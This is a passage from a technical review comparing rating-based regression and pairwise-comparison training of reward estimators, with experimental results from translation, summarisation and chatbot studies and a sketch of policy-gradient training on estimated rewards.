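| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
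| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their "errors" are the share of answers that disagreed. Rating taglines is the task most like judging translations, and comparisons were no more consistent than ratings there. Similarly, in the Heidelberg result, comparing didn't clearly improve agreement between raters.

If all pairs in a task had the same quality gap, the error rates for the first five tasks would imply a w of about 0.75v for circles, 0.9v for piano notes, 1.3v for spelling, 1.4v for ages and 1.6v for distances. The threshold of 1.27v applies only to items of nearly equal quality, and the 6% error rate for circles implies a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations, so the full formula is needed here. By that formula, a comparison gives more information than two ratings only for piano notes, about the same for spelling,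 and less for circles, ages and distances. Comparisons have a clearer advantage in time, but workers who compared items in pairs may have given only half as many answers. If each item appeared once in each version, a comparison took 44% to 73% as long as two ratings. Comparisons would then give more information per minute in four of the five tasks and about the same as ratings for distances.

The researchers also estimated the qualities from five workers' answers at a time. For spelling, the average squared error was almost the same with scores (0.350) as with comparisons (0.358). For piano notes, it was 0.508 with scores and 0.444 with comparisons, a difference similar in size to the reported margins of error. For distances, it was much higher with scores (0.330) than with comparisons (0.168). But the distance result is doubtful, because the 2014 paper listed an error rate of 46% for scored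 distances, which the 2015 paper changed to 20% without changing the estimates. The estimates from scores ordered the distances barely better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with workers getting four out of five pairs right.

They advise collecting a few judgements of both kinds on items with known answers, and measuring the noise, before choosing a format. This advice is more reliable than any general verdict on which format is better. For translation, experts would first need to establish the quality of a small sample.

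### What happens when ratings are biased

Random noise averages out, but raters may also use the scale in a distorted way. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed how this distortion affects the learned policy in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*. In a contextual bandit problem, a policy receives an input, chooses one of several outputs and gets a reward. Here the policy learns from a fixed set of human judgements, as in the Heidelberg study.

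Their model lets a rater's average score be any increasing function of true quality. Average scores therefore rank outputs correctly, but they may shrink some differences in quality and stretch others. In their main example, quality runs from 0 to 1 and the average rating is its square. An output of quality 0.1 gets an average rating of 0.01, so telling it apart from one of quality 0 takes ratings ten times as precise, or about a hundred times as many, as it would if the average rating equaled quality.

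With this distortion, the loss from choosing worse outputs shrinks no faster than 1/n^(1/4) in the worst case, so halving it takes 16 times as many ratings. If comparisons instead follow an undistorted Bradley–Terry model, the loss shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

Learning from ratings can also fail completely. The algorithm that Ji and colleagues study averages the ratings for each output and subtracts a penalty if there are few of them, to guard against lucky scores. It bases the penalty on the variance of the noise. If extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution, some poor outputs with only one or two ratings still score highest, and in the worst case the loss never disappears. Developers could avoid this if they knew the full shape of the noise distribution, but they rarely do.

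So far, the model has assumed that ratings are distorted and comparisons are unbiased. Ji and colleagues then apply the same distortion to both, so that raters compare the distorted qualities. For one input with two outputs, they prove that ratings need fewer samples than comparisons whenever the ratings' noise variance is at most 4. Since average ratings run from 0 to 1, a variance of 4 means a typical error twice as large as the scale. The information calculation puts the break-even variance nearer to 1, but a rater with that variance is still very noisy.

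Ratings win so easily partly because the model limits how decisive comparisons can be. With qualities between 0 and 1, the Bradley–Terry formula lets the best output beat the worst only 73% of the time. Real raters are often more decisive, as when all fourteen Heidelberg raters preferred "multicellular communities". The result still shows that comparisons have no built-in advantage and need less noise or bias than ratings to win. Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of comparisons that they probably have less of both. This is plausible, but the measurements from Heidelberg and Mechanical Turk support it only for some tasks.

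### From low squared error to correct order

A developer may train by regression but care mainly about whether the estimator ranks outputs correctly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, prove a bound that connects the two aims. Let e₁ and e₂ be the estimator's errors on two outputs. Its error in the gap is e₁ − e₂, and because the logistic function never rises more steeply than 1/4, the predicted preference probability is off by at most a quarter of that. Averaged over pairs, this gives

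average error in probability ≤ ¼ × √(2 × MSE).

The factor of 2 assumes that the errors on the two outputs don't tend to have opposite signs. If they might, the factor is 4. With a factor of 2 and a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the MSE is 0.01 and the predicted probabilities are off by at most 3.5 percentage points on average.

A predicted probability can be nearly right and still fall on the wrong side of 50%, so this result does not by itself limit misordering, although Zhang and colleagues describe it that way. Misordering can be bounded directly, because the estimator reverses a pair with gap g only if e₁ − e₂ is at least g. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 2 × MSE/g² of all pairs can have a gap of g or more and still be in the wrong order. For an MSE of 0.01, the bound is 8% for gaps of at least 0.5 and 50% for gaps of at least 0.2. For gaps of at least 0.1, it exceeds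 100% and is therefore uninformative.

An estimator with low squared error therefore makes few serious mistakes, but it may still confuse similar outputs. An estimator that gives every translation the average score can have a fairly low squared error if most translations are of similar quality, but it can't rank them.

Accurate preference predictions do not guarantee a small squared error, even for large gaps. An estimator can predict every preference perfectly and still have an arbitrarily large squared error because of its input offsets. Even without offsets, gaps of 5 and 10 give preference probabilities of 99.3% and 99.995%, so a tiny error in probability can correspond to a large error in the gap.

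### The case for graded judgements

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers need more than the correct order of answers, because improving a model often means deciding which prompts matter most. In their illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another improves the style of two other answers. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the medical correction is worth far more.

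They turn this into an impossibility theorem. Suppose two models differ only on two prompts, with model A better on the first and model B better on the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt and prefers A, while another cares more about the second and prefers B. Both agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so they produce the same comparisons. Any algorithm that learns only from those comparisons must choose the same model for both developers, so it will be wrong for one of them no matter how many comparisons it gets.

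The Bradley–Terry model infers how much better one answer is than another from how often raters choose each. Whitfill and Slocum argue that raters would almost always choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over one with it, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model would estimate the two improvements to be about equal even though the second matters much more. Most datasets also have only one judgement per pair, so they don't show how often raters would agree.

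Their remedy is to ask how much money an improvement from one answer to another is worth. They collected over 25,000 such judgements from five people, who reported that each took about 6–10% longer than a simple choice. The estimator then minimises

(r̂(x, y′) − r̂(x, y) − m)²,

where m is the stated amount for moving from answer y to answer y′. No money changed hands, but dividing by the standard deviation of each person's amounts corrects for those who name large sums for everything.

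In one test, people said which of two models they preferred overall when the models differed on three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on simple choices. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, so the extra information usually did not change the result.

The theorem applies only when a policy has to give a worse answer to one prompt to give a better answer to another, so it doesn't show that alignment always needs cardinal feedback. If a policy could improve its answer to every prompt separately, knowing the best answer to each would be enough. To show that such trade-offs occur, Whitfill and Slocum trained a policy directly on comparisons and found that its loss rose on 27 of 100 validation examples. Some of those increases may reflect overfitting rather than a conflict between prompts.

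The theorem also covers only comparisons of answers to the same prompt. Asking people which of two improvements matters more, or which of two whole models they prefer, would reveal how they weigh prompts without numerical ratings.

The argument also doesn't show that people should rate single outputs. Whitfill and Slocum prove that adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change which model is best. A developer needs differences between rewards to be comparable across prompts, but doesn't need absolute levels. Ratings from 1 to 5 provide such differences only if a step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as a step from 4 to 5. Averaging the ratings, as was done in the Heidelberg study, requires the same assumption.

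### From separate items to a neural estimator

The impossibility theorem and the input offset apply to any estimator. The results on how fast errors shrink are harder to apply. Shah and colleagues estimate a separate score for each item and assume that raters compare every pair at least twice, which would take at least 639,200 comparisons for 800 translations. They also assume that noise is normally distributed with the same variance for every item, whereas the crowd ratings that Nguyen and colleagues examined were several times noisier for mid-quality translations than for very poor ones. Ji and colleagues likewise learn a separate reward for each output. For 800 outputs with quality between 0 and 1, their guarantee for comparisons contains a factor of about two trillion, so it is too loose to be useful for a small dataset.

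A neural estimator instead learns which features of a text indicate quality, and this strengthens the case for ratings. Suppose quality depends on one feature, such as the number of untranslated words, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and the estimator has to learn its weight. Let c be the feature's correlation between two translations of the same sentence. On average, two ratings provide 2/v of information about the weight, while one comparison provides about 1.27(1 − c)/w if the gaps are small. With c = 0.5, the comparison is more informative only if w is below 0.32v, a much stricter condition than before. Ratings do better here because they let the estimator learn from differences between translations of different sentences, as well as between translations of the same sentence.

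But sentences also differ in quality for reasons the feature doesn't capture, such as an unusually difficult source. This variation acts as extra noise in the ratings but cancels in comparisons. If it is large enough, only the difference between the two ratings remains useful, and the threshold returns to 1.27v. Ratings should therefore have the greatest advantage when the estimator's features explain why some sentences are translated better than others.

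## Experiments that compare regression and pairwise estimators

Researchers who have trained both kinds of estimator disagree about which is more accurate. Regression did clearly better in the Heidelberg study, pairwise training did slightly better on news summaries, and the two did almost equally well on chatbot answers. Differences between the studies other than the loss explain much of this disagreement.

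### Two small datasets with opposite results

Kreutzer and colleagues trained both kinds of estimator on three sets of judgements: those from all raters, those from only the most self-consistent raters, and simulated judgements calculated from sentence-level BLEU. The table gives each estimator's rank correlation with TER on the 1,314 test translations. A more negative correlation is better.

| Training judgements | Regression | Pairwise |
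|---|---|---|
| Human, all raters | −0.219 | −0.131 |
| Human, filtered raters | −0.234 | −0.126 |
| Simulated | −0.257 | −0.131 |

With a test set of this size, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.03. Regression's advantage of 0.09 on the full human data is probably too large to come from the choice of test translations, but the effects of filtering, 0.015 and 0.005, could easily be chance. The researchers give one figure per estimator, so it's unclear how much the results would change with a different random starting point.

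All six correlations are weak. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that the estimators, especially the pairwise ones, overfitted the small dataset. Rater noise doesn't seem to be the main problem for pairwise training, because replacing the human judgments with exact BLEU scores didn't improve its result.

Böhm and colleagues got the opposite result with their 2,500 rated summaries. They split the data into five parts and tested on each in turn. The table shows the average rank correlation with human ratings for each source of features, using either the general-purpose network or SimRed, the restricted design based on sentence similarity.

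| Network | Source of features | Regression | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Convolutional network | 0.311 | 0.318 |
| General | Combined word vectors | 0.313 | 0.354 |
| General | Frozen BERT | 0.487 | 0.505 |
| SimRed | Convolutional network | 0.340 | 0.396 |
| SimRed | Combined word vectors | 0.354 | 0.370 |
| SimRed | Frozen BERT | 0.266 | 0.325 |

Pairwise training did better in all six cases, by an average of 0.03, which is small compared with the 0.15 or more that BERT added to the general network. The best pairwise estimator was significantly better than every estimator that didn't combine BERT with the general network, but the researchers don't claim that it was significantly better than its regression counterpart.

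Results on other measures were less one-sided. Regression had the higher Pearson correlation, which uses scores instead of ranks, in two of the six cases. The researchers also checked how well each estimator identified good summaries, meaning those with an average rating of at least 0.5 that were also among the best two for their article. With BERT and the general network, 55.6% of the summaries selected by the pairwise estimator were good, compared with 54.4% for regression. An older model based on hand-designed features did equally badly with either loss.

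### Why the two studies disagree

Böhm and colleagues think pairwise training did better because it teaches the network to rank summaries correctly. But it does the same for translations, so this can't explain why regression did better in the Heidelberg experiments. Neither group investigated the conflict, so the explanations below are inferences from the experimental setups.

One difference between the experiments is the number of outputs per input. The ratings of N outputs for one input contain one overall level and N − 1 independent gaps. Regression uses both, while pairwise training uses only the gaps. Pairwise training therefore ignored half of the information in the ratings in Heidelberg, where there were two translations per sentence, but only a fifth with five summaries per article. If an estimator can learn something about quality from the levels, for example that translations full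 of untranslated words score badly whatever the source, then pairwise training could have lost much more useful information in Heidelberg.

The auxiliary data weakens this explanation somewhat. Four-fifths of the training batches came from sentences with nine translations each, so the pairwise estimator usually had plenty of score differences to learn from. But only regression could use the auxiliary data to learn which German sentences tend to get low BLEU scores.

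That knowledge probably also helped in the test. Kreutzer and colleagues report a single correlation for the whole test set, as is usual in translation quality estimation. The correlation appears to pool all the translations, so to score well an estimator would have to rank translations of different sentences against each other. A pairwise estimator can order the translations of each sentence correctly and still do badly on such a test because of its input offsets.

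A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose quality varies by W among translations of the same sentence and by B between sentences, both measured as variances. Suppose also that an estimator gets every gap within a sentence exactly right, but adds offsets with variance V that have nothing to do with quality. Its correlation with quality across the whole test set is

W / √((W + B)(W + V)).

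If W and B are both 1, the results are as follows:

| Variance of the offsets | Correlation within a sentence | Correlation across all sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Even without offsets, the estimator reaches only 0.71, because it gives every sentence the same average score although some sentences have better translations than others.

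Böhm and colleagues report a "summary-level correlation" but don't say whether they calculated it separately for each article. They chose this measure because ROUGE, a common automatic measure of summary quality, can hardly distinguish good from mediocre summaries of the same document, which suggests they calculated it within each article. If so, offsets could not have hurt their pairwise estimators. If they instead pooled summaries across articles, pairwise training did better despite its offsets, and pooling would explain less of the conflict.

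Heidelberg raters compared translations directly, while Böhm and colleagues derived their pairs from ratings. The two Heidelberg estimators were therefore trained on different people's judgements. But this can't be the main reason regression did better there, because its lead was even larger in the simulation, where both estimators were trained on the same BLEU scores.

The simulation is the best evidence that the missing level caused the trouble. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that its pairwise labels were too inexpressive, but these labels are exact. If the BLEU gap is d and the estimator predicts a gap of d̂, the pairwise loss exceeds its minimum by about

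⅛ (d̂ − d)²

when both gaps are small. For gaps of up to 1, the factor falls only to about 0.10. In this experiment, then, pairwise training was nearly the same as regression on the BLEU gaps. The main thing it lacked was the level.

Learning the levels may have helped the regression estimator measure translation quality better, or it may only have helped it rank translations of different sentences in the test. The policy trained on the regression estimator also did slightly better, so the advantage may not have come entirely from the test. Calculating the correlation separately for the translations of each sentence would help settle the question.

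Differences in rating level can also harm regression. Articles may differ in their average ratings because some are harder to summarise, or because stricter workers happened to rate them. A regression estimator has to fit these differences, and with about 320 training articles it may memorise them instead of learning anything useful. They don't affect pairwise training. Rater strictness couldn't distort the Heidelberg levels in this way, because every rater scored every translation.

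### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Wang and colleagues designed HelpSteer2-Preference to make the comparison fairer. The annotators both rated and compared the same answers, so each estimator could train on judgements collected for its own loss. All the estimators started from the same language model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

The test was RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. An estimator gets a prompt right if it gives the better answer a higher score, so input offsets have no effect. The overall score is the average of four category scores.

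| Estimator | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Standard pairwise | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Pairwise with margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled pairwise | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then standard pairwise | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
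| Regression, then pairwise with margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Regression, then scaled pairwise | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Regression beat standard pairwise training by 1.5 points, even though the test did not measure absolute score levels. This is probably because the standard pairwise loss also does not account for how strong each preference is. Scaling the loss by preference strength removed most of the difference.

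The remaining difference of 0.3 points is too small to mean much. An accuracy of 93% on 2,985 pairs has a standard error of about half a point, and the overall score is probably less certain because it weights small and large categories equally. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the annotations.

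No method was consistently best across the categories either. Standard pairwise training was the best method for reasoning, where one answer is correct and the other isn't. It was the worst for safety and among the worst for hard chat, where both answers may be good.

Training on ratings first and comparisons second worked best, but only with the scaled loss. After the regression stage, standard pairwise training slightly lowered the score, and the margin loss left it unchanged. Extrapolating the parameters raised the best score from 93.7 to 94.1, but the researchers tried 29 settings to choose how far to extrapolate, so part of that gain may come from the search.

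Wang and colleagues also tried a different kind of pairwise model that reads both answers together and picks the better one. It scored 90.0 at best. Training it to write out the annotators' reasons before choosing lowered the score to 88.1. They suspect the task is harder because the model has to judge both answers and then compare its judgements, while the other estimators score one answer at a time. They caution that a larger dataset, or one with more structured explanations, might give a different result.

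The matching was not perfect. Cleaning left only 6,766 pairs for pairwise training, none of them ties, so the regression models had more data if they trained on all the rated answers.

RewardBench measures GPT-4's preferences as well as people's, because GPT-4 decided which answer was better in some of the hard-chat tests. The researchers' best model scored within about 2 points of a leading competitor on the tests labelled by people, but trailed it by 11 to 19 points on those labelled by GPT-4. They suggest that the competitor's training data included GPT-4's judgements. This matters less for comparing the losses, because all of their own models learned from the same annotators.

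### Translation metrics trained on pairs

Tan and Monz argue that human ratings of translations are too inconsistent for regression, and that learning from pairs is more reliable. To test this, they trained a version of ReMedy from XLM-R Large, the multilingual language model that also underlies COMET-22-DA, a regression metric from another team. The table compares these two models, along with some larger ones, on translations from the 2022 round of an annual competition. It shows how often each model matched human judgments about which of two translation systems was better, and about individual translations.

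| Model | Training | Parameters | Systems | Individual translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22-DA | Regression | 0.5 billion | 82.8% | 54.5% |
| ReMedy | Pairwise | 0.5 billion | 85.8% | 55.4% |
| ReMedy, standard loss only | Pairwise | 2 billion | 79.6% | 52.2% |
| ReMedy, complete | Pairwise | 2 billion | 90.5% | 55.9% |
| MetricX-XXL | Regression | 13 billion | 85.0% | 58.8% |
| ReMedy, complete | Pairwise | 9 billion | 91.2% | 58.9% |

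Of the two smallest models, the pairwise one scores 3.0 points higher for systems and 0.9 points higher for individual translations. The paper's text gives the system-level difference as 2.6 points, which doesn't match its table. Nearly all of the gain for individual translations comes from English to Russian, where accuracy rose from 49.5% to 52.2%. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 points each for English to German and Chinese to English.

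The pairwise loss alone can't account for the improvement. Trained with only the standard pairwise loss, a ReMedy model four times the size of COMET-22-DA was less accurate than it on both measures. ReMedy did better only after Tan and Monz added the penalty that keeps scores between −3 and 3. The two small models also differ in architecture, since COMET-22-DA uses separate representations of the source, translation and reference, while ReMedy scores a single representation of the whole input. COMET-22-DA was also trained on standardised ratings, and ReMedy on pairs built from raw ones. A cleaner test would train the same network on the same ratings with each loss.

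The full version of ReMedy also includes a calibration step, which passes every score through a logistic function to spread the results more evenly between 0 and 1. Calibration raised accuracy on individual translations from 55.2% to 55.9%, although it can't change which of two translations scores higher. The gain probably comes from ties, because the accuracy measure counts two translations as tied if their scores are close enough, and calibration changes how close they are.

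ReMedy's pairs come from the same noisy ratings that a regression model would use. Forming pairs removes the effect of a rater's strictness but not the rating errors specific to one translation, so it helps most when the same person has rated all the translations of a passage.

These measures also suit pairwise training. Competing systems translate the same texts, so an input offset raises all their averages equally and doesn't change their ranking. In the Heidelberg test, such offsets probably didn't cancel out.

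Among the larger models, the 9-billion-parameter ReMedy beat MetricX-XXL by 6.2 points at ranking translation systems and by 0.1 points at ranking individual translations. On the 2024 data, it trailed XCOMET, another regression metric, by 0.2 points for systems but led by 2.6 points for individual translations. These metrics are built on different language models, so the results are only weak evidence about the effect of the loss itself.

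### Wrong labels and comparisons across prompts

Developers can also turn comparisons into a separate target for each answer by labeling every preferred answer 1 and every rejected answer 0. They then train an ordinary classifier on the answers one at a time. The reward is the classifier's score before the logistic function turns it into a probability. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* describes this simple method and argues that it is enough, because a reward only has to put answers in the right order and doesn't need to predict how often raters would choose each one.

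For a pair where the preferred answer scores r₁ and the rejected one r₂, the classifier's loss is

−log σ(r₁) − log σ(−r₂).

Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, the classifier's loss changes if both scores rise by the same amount. For any given gap between the scores, it is lowest when they are equally far above and below zero, so the scores for each input can't be shifted freely. But they still show only how an answer compares with its alternative, not how good it is, because a pair of excellent answers gets the same labels as a pair of poor ones, 1 for the preferred answer and 0 for the other.

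The researchers compared the two losses using six language models and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of an annotator, with random errors that were more common when two answers were similar in quality. To test an estimator, they had it choose the best of 500 answers to each prompt and checked its choices with the same reward model.

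With 40,000 comparisons, the Bradley–Terry estimators did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As the error rate rose towards 38%, the classifiers lost less accuracy and became the better estimators. At a fixed level of annotator skill, the classifiers also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

The rough noise estimates for the Heidelberg comparisons imply that a single rater picked the worse translation about 29% of the time, and a majority of the fourteen raters would be wrong on a little over 10% of pairs. A project that collects one judgement per pair might therefore do better with a classifier, while one that collects many could use either. But the errors in these experiments were artificial, and even the smallest dataset had more than twelve times as many pairs as the Heidelberg study.

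The same paper tests comparisons between answers to different prompts. These answers tend to differ more in quality, so annotators are more likely to judge them correctly. Suppose answers to the same prompt are so close in quality that annotators get only 67.5% of comparisons right. If average quality varies as much between prompts as individual answers vary within a prompt, annotators would get 72.5% of cross-prompt comparisons right.

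In the experiments, estimators trained on cross-prompt comparisons chose better answers than those trained on the usual comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The benefit was largest when the two answers to each prompt were of similar quality, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best of ten answers with the worst. Randomly chosen answers were about as similar as those chosen to be similar, so cross-prompt comparisons could also help with ordinary datasets.

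This is further evidence that learning about levels can help an estimator choose among answers to a single prompt, which is one of the two possible explanations for the Heidelberg result. But the simulated annotator made these comparisons by subtracting two scores, and people may find such comparisons much harder. If the annotator model had learned only from comparisons within prompts, its scores would also contain an arbitrary offset for each prompt.

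### Learning how strong a preference is

The HelpSteer2-Preference results suggest that pairwise training works less well when it ignores the strength of preferences. Annotators can report this strength, but that takes extra effort, and they may not all use the labels the same way. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates strength from signals that a project may already have, such as how quickly an annotator answered or how many annotators agreed.

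People often answer quickly when they have a clear preference, but some answer quickly regardless. ResponseRank therefore compares signals of preference strength, such as response time, only within groups where they are roughly comparable, for example among one annotator's answers. It ranks the comparisons in each group from the strongest preference to the weakest, and training encourages larger score gaps for stronger preferences.

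If d₁, d₂, …, dₖ are the preferred answers' leads, in order from the strongest preference to the weakest, the model gives the ranking the probability

P = Π exp(dⱼ) / (exp(dⱼ) + exp(dⱼ₊₁) + … + exp(dₖ) + 1).

This is the Plackett–Luce model applied to comparisons instead of answers. The 1 in the denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a lead of zero. Ranking it last pushes every real lead above zero. With only one real comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

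Suppose a group has two comparisons, one with a strong preference and one with a weak preference. If the estimator gives the strong one a lead of 2 and the weak one a lead of 1, the probability of the correct ranking is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. Swapping the leads lowers the probability to 0.22. The standard pairwise loss is the same in both cases because it is just the sum of the losses for the two leads.

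Kaufmann and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with simulated response times. It matched standard pairwise training using 61–83% as much data. Shuffling the response times made the method perform worse, which indicates that it was using the information in them.

They then used MultiPref, the dataset of chatbot answers in which four annotators judged each pair. They trained each version 30 times and tested it on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark.

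- **Agreement between annotators:** Accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points over standard pairwise training. The method matched the standard result with about 30% fewer pairs.
- **Stated strength:** When annotators had said whether a preference was slight or clear, accuracy rose by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41).
- **Response time:** This signal did not help. Annotators also had to explain their choices and answer other questions, which may have hidden any link between speed and strength.

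Compared with standard training of the same length, even random rankings improved accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs, but not on RewardBench 2. The ranking loss therefore seems to reduce overfitting as well as teach the estimator about strength.

The gain from agreement may also come simply from using information about preference strength, which the standard model in the main comparison lacked. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss can use that information too, by taking the vote share from the four judgements per pair as a soft label, as in the Heidelberg study. The result therefore doesn't show that ranking the comparisons works better than soft labels. A project that collects only one judgement per pair can't measure agreement.

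Stated strength helped more in HelpSteer2-Preference, where scaling the loss by it added 1.2 points. Wang and colleagues averaged three annotators' strength ratings, which probably reduced the noise, and used three levels of strength. Kaufmann and colleagues used individual labels with two levels.

ResponseRank uses only the gaps between scores, so it doesn't remove input offsets. It does make gaps comparable across prompts, which is what Whitfill and Slocum want from cardinal judgements. But a ranking shows only which of two preferences is stronger, and establishing how much stronger may take many overlapping rankings.

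### Conditions that favour each loss

The table brings together the direct comparisons of regression with pairwise training. The figures from different rows are not comparable with each other.

| Study | Training data | Source of pairs | Measure | Regression | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues, human | 800 translations, 2 per sentence | Separate comparisons | Rank correlation with TER, apparently pooled | −0.22 | −0.13 |
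| Kreutzer and colleagues, simulated | The same translations | BLEU scores | The same | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| Böhm and colleagues, BERT | 2,500 summaries, 5 per article | Ratings | Rank correlation with human ratings | 0.487 | 0.505 |
| Wang and colleagues | Chatbot answers, 2 per prompt | Separate comparisons | Accuracy within prompts | 93.0% | 91.5% standard, 92.7% scaled |
| Tan and Monz, 0.5 billion parameters | Competition translations | Ratings | Accuracy for systems | 82.8% | 85.8% |
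| Tan and Monz, 0.5 billion parameters | Competition translations | Ratings | Accuracy for individual translations | 54.5% | 55.4% |

Regression is better when a developer needs to compare scores across inputs, for example to filter training data, which is the use Wang and colleagues recommend it for. It also has an advantage when each input has only two outputs and the same people rate everything, because the rating levels then contain useful information and little distortion from differences in raters' strictness. All of these conditions held for the Heidelberg ratings.

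Pairwise training makes more sense when each input has several outputs, the estimator only has to choose among them, and different raters handle different inputs. Ignoring the absolute level of the ratings then loses little, and it keeps the estimator from learning differences in how strict the raters were. But the standard pairwise loss is a poor default. In both HelpSteer2-Preference and ReMedy, pairwise training matched or beat regression only after the loss was modified to use the strength of preferences or to control the size of the scores.

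Developers who already have ratings for several outputs per input can try both losses without collecting more judgements. They should test both estimators on held-out inputs and measure accuracy separately within inputs and across them. If the pairwise estimator does well within inputs but badly across them, offsets are the likely cause, and they can decide whether the offsets matter for the intended use.

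## Reinforcement learning with estimated rewards

Once an estimator can score any translation, the policy can train on as many samples as the developers can generate. In the Heidelberg study, this raised BLEU by 1.1 points with the regression estimator and 0.8 points with the pairwise one. The same policy improved much more with a reward calculated with reference translations.

### The training loop

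Each round of training has four steps. The policy samples translations of a source sentence, the estimator scores them, the program subtracts a baseline from each score, and an update makes translations with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable. The aim is to maximise the expected estimated reward,

J = E[r̂(x, y)],

where x comes from the training set and y from the policy. The gradient of J with respect to the policy's parameters is

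∇J = E[(r̂(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x)].

The baseline b can be any number that doesn't depend on the sampled output. It doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1 and ∇ log π therefore averages to zero. But it strongly affects how much the gradient varies from one sample to the next.

If b is the policy's average reward for that input, the difference r̂ − b is called the advantage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simple policy that gives each output a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. If the outputs share no features, each logit changes at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage. Suppose a sentence has three possible translations:

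| Translation | Probability | Estimated reward | Advantage | Probability × advantage | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.5 | −0.06 | −0.036 | 49.4% |
| B | 30% | 0.8 | +0.24 | +0.072 | 42.4% |
| C | 10% | 0.2 | −0.36 | −0.036 | 8.2% |

The average reward is 0.56, so only B has a positive advantage. The last column shows the result of adding five times the previous column to the logits, which raises the average reward to 0.60. C is much worse than A, but its logit falls by the same amount because the policy rarely produces C.

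Kreutzer and colleagues approximated the expectation with five sampled translations per sentence and used the running average of all past rewards as the baseline.

### Learning directly from the log

For comparison, they also trained a policy on the 800 rated translations without an estimator. The objective was

(1/H) × Σ r(y) π̄(y | x), summed over the log,

where π̄ is the translation's probability divided by the total probability of all the logged translations in the same training batch. The division removes the incentive to make every logged translation more probable.

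Suppose a batch contains two equally probable translations with ratings of 0.9 and 0.2. Each has a share of one half, so the batch contributes 0.55 to the sum. Doubling both probabilities leaves the shares and the contribution unchanged. Doubling only the better translation's probability raises its share to two thirds and the contribution to 0.67.

As a side effect, the division would give nearly all the weight to the short translations in a batch, because a batch mixes translations of different sentences and long translations have far lower probabilities than short ones. If every token has a probability of 70%, a translation of 20 tokens is more than a thousand times as probable as one of 40.

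The division also does not help translations outside the log, which can still gain probability only by accident, for example by sharing words with a highly rated translation.

A third objective combines the two approaches. In their 2020 overview, Kreutzer and colleagues describe the doubly robust objective, which for each logged translation y adds up

(r(y) − r̂(y)) π(y | x) + Σ r̂(y′) π(y′ | x),

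where the sum covers translations y′ sampled from the policy. The second term is ordinary training on estimated rewards. The first corrects the estimator where a human rating exists. If the estimator gives a logged translation 0.7 and people gave it 0.4, the first term pushes its probability down with a weight of 0.3. In simulations, this objective considerably narrowed the gap between learning from a fixed log and learning from live feedback, even with an imperfect estimator. The Heidelberg experiments didn't include it, so the human ratings affected those policies either directly or through the estimator, never both ways at once.

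### Five samples at a low temperature

An estimator trained on 800 translations is most reliable for similar translations, so Kreutzer and colleagues tried to keep the policy's samples close to those. They used the sampling temperature τ, which divides the policy's logits before they are converted to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, each token's probability is squared and then rescaled so that the total is 1. Probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%.

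The effect builds up over a sentence. Suppose the policy gives its most likely token a probability of 90% and a single alternative 10% at each of thirty steps. At a temperature of 1, it would sample its most likely translation 4% of the time. At 0.5, the most likely token has a probability of 98.8%, and the policy would sample its most likely translation 69% of the time.

Five samples approximate the expected reward better than one, but the researchers had to reduce the batch size from 60 to 20 sentences to fit them into memory. The low temperature also makes the extra samples less useful. In the thirty-token example, all five would be identical about 16% of the time, leaving no different translations to compare.

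Staying close to the policy's most probable translation was especially sensible here because the policy started as the general system, and the estimator's auxiliary data consisted of that system's nine highest-ranked translations of each sentence. The policy's likely outputs therefore resembled most of the estimator's training data.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a small simulation in which a policy chooses points on a plane and a reward estimator is accurate for the points the policy chooses at first. As the policy moved away from those points, the estimator quickly became less accurate, and the true reward rose and then fell.

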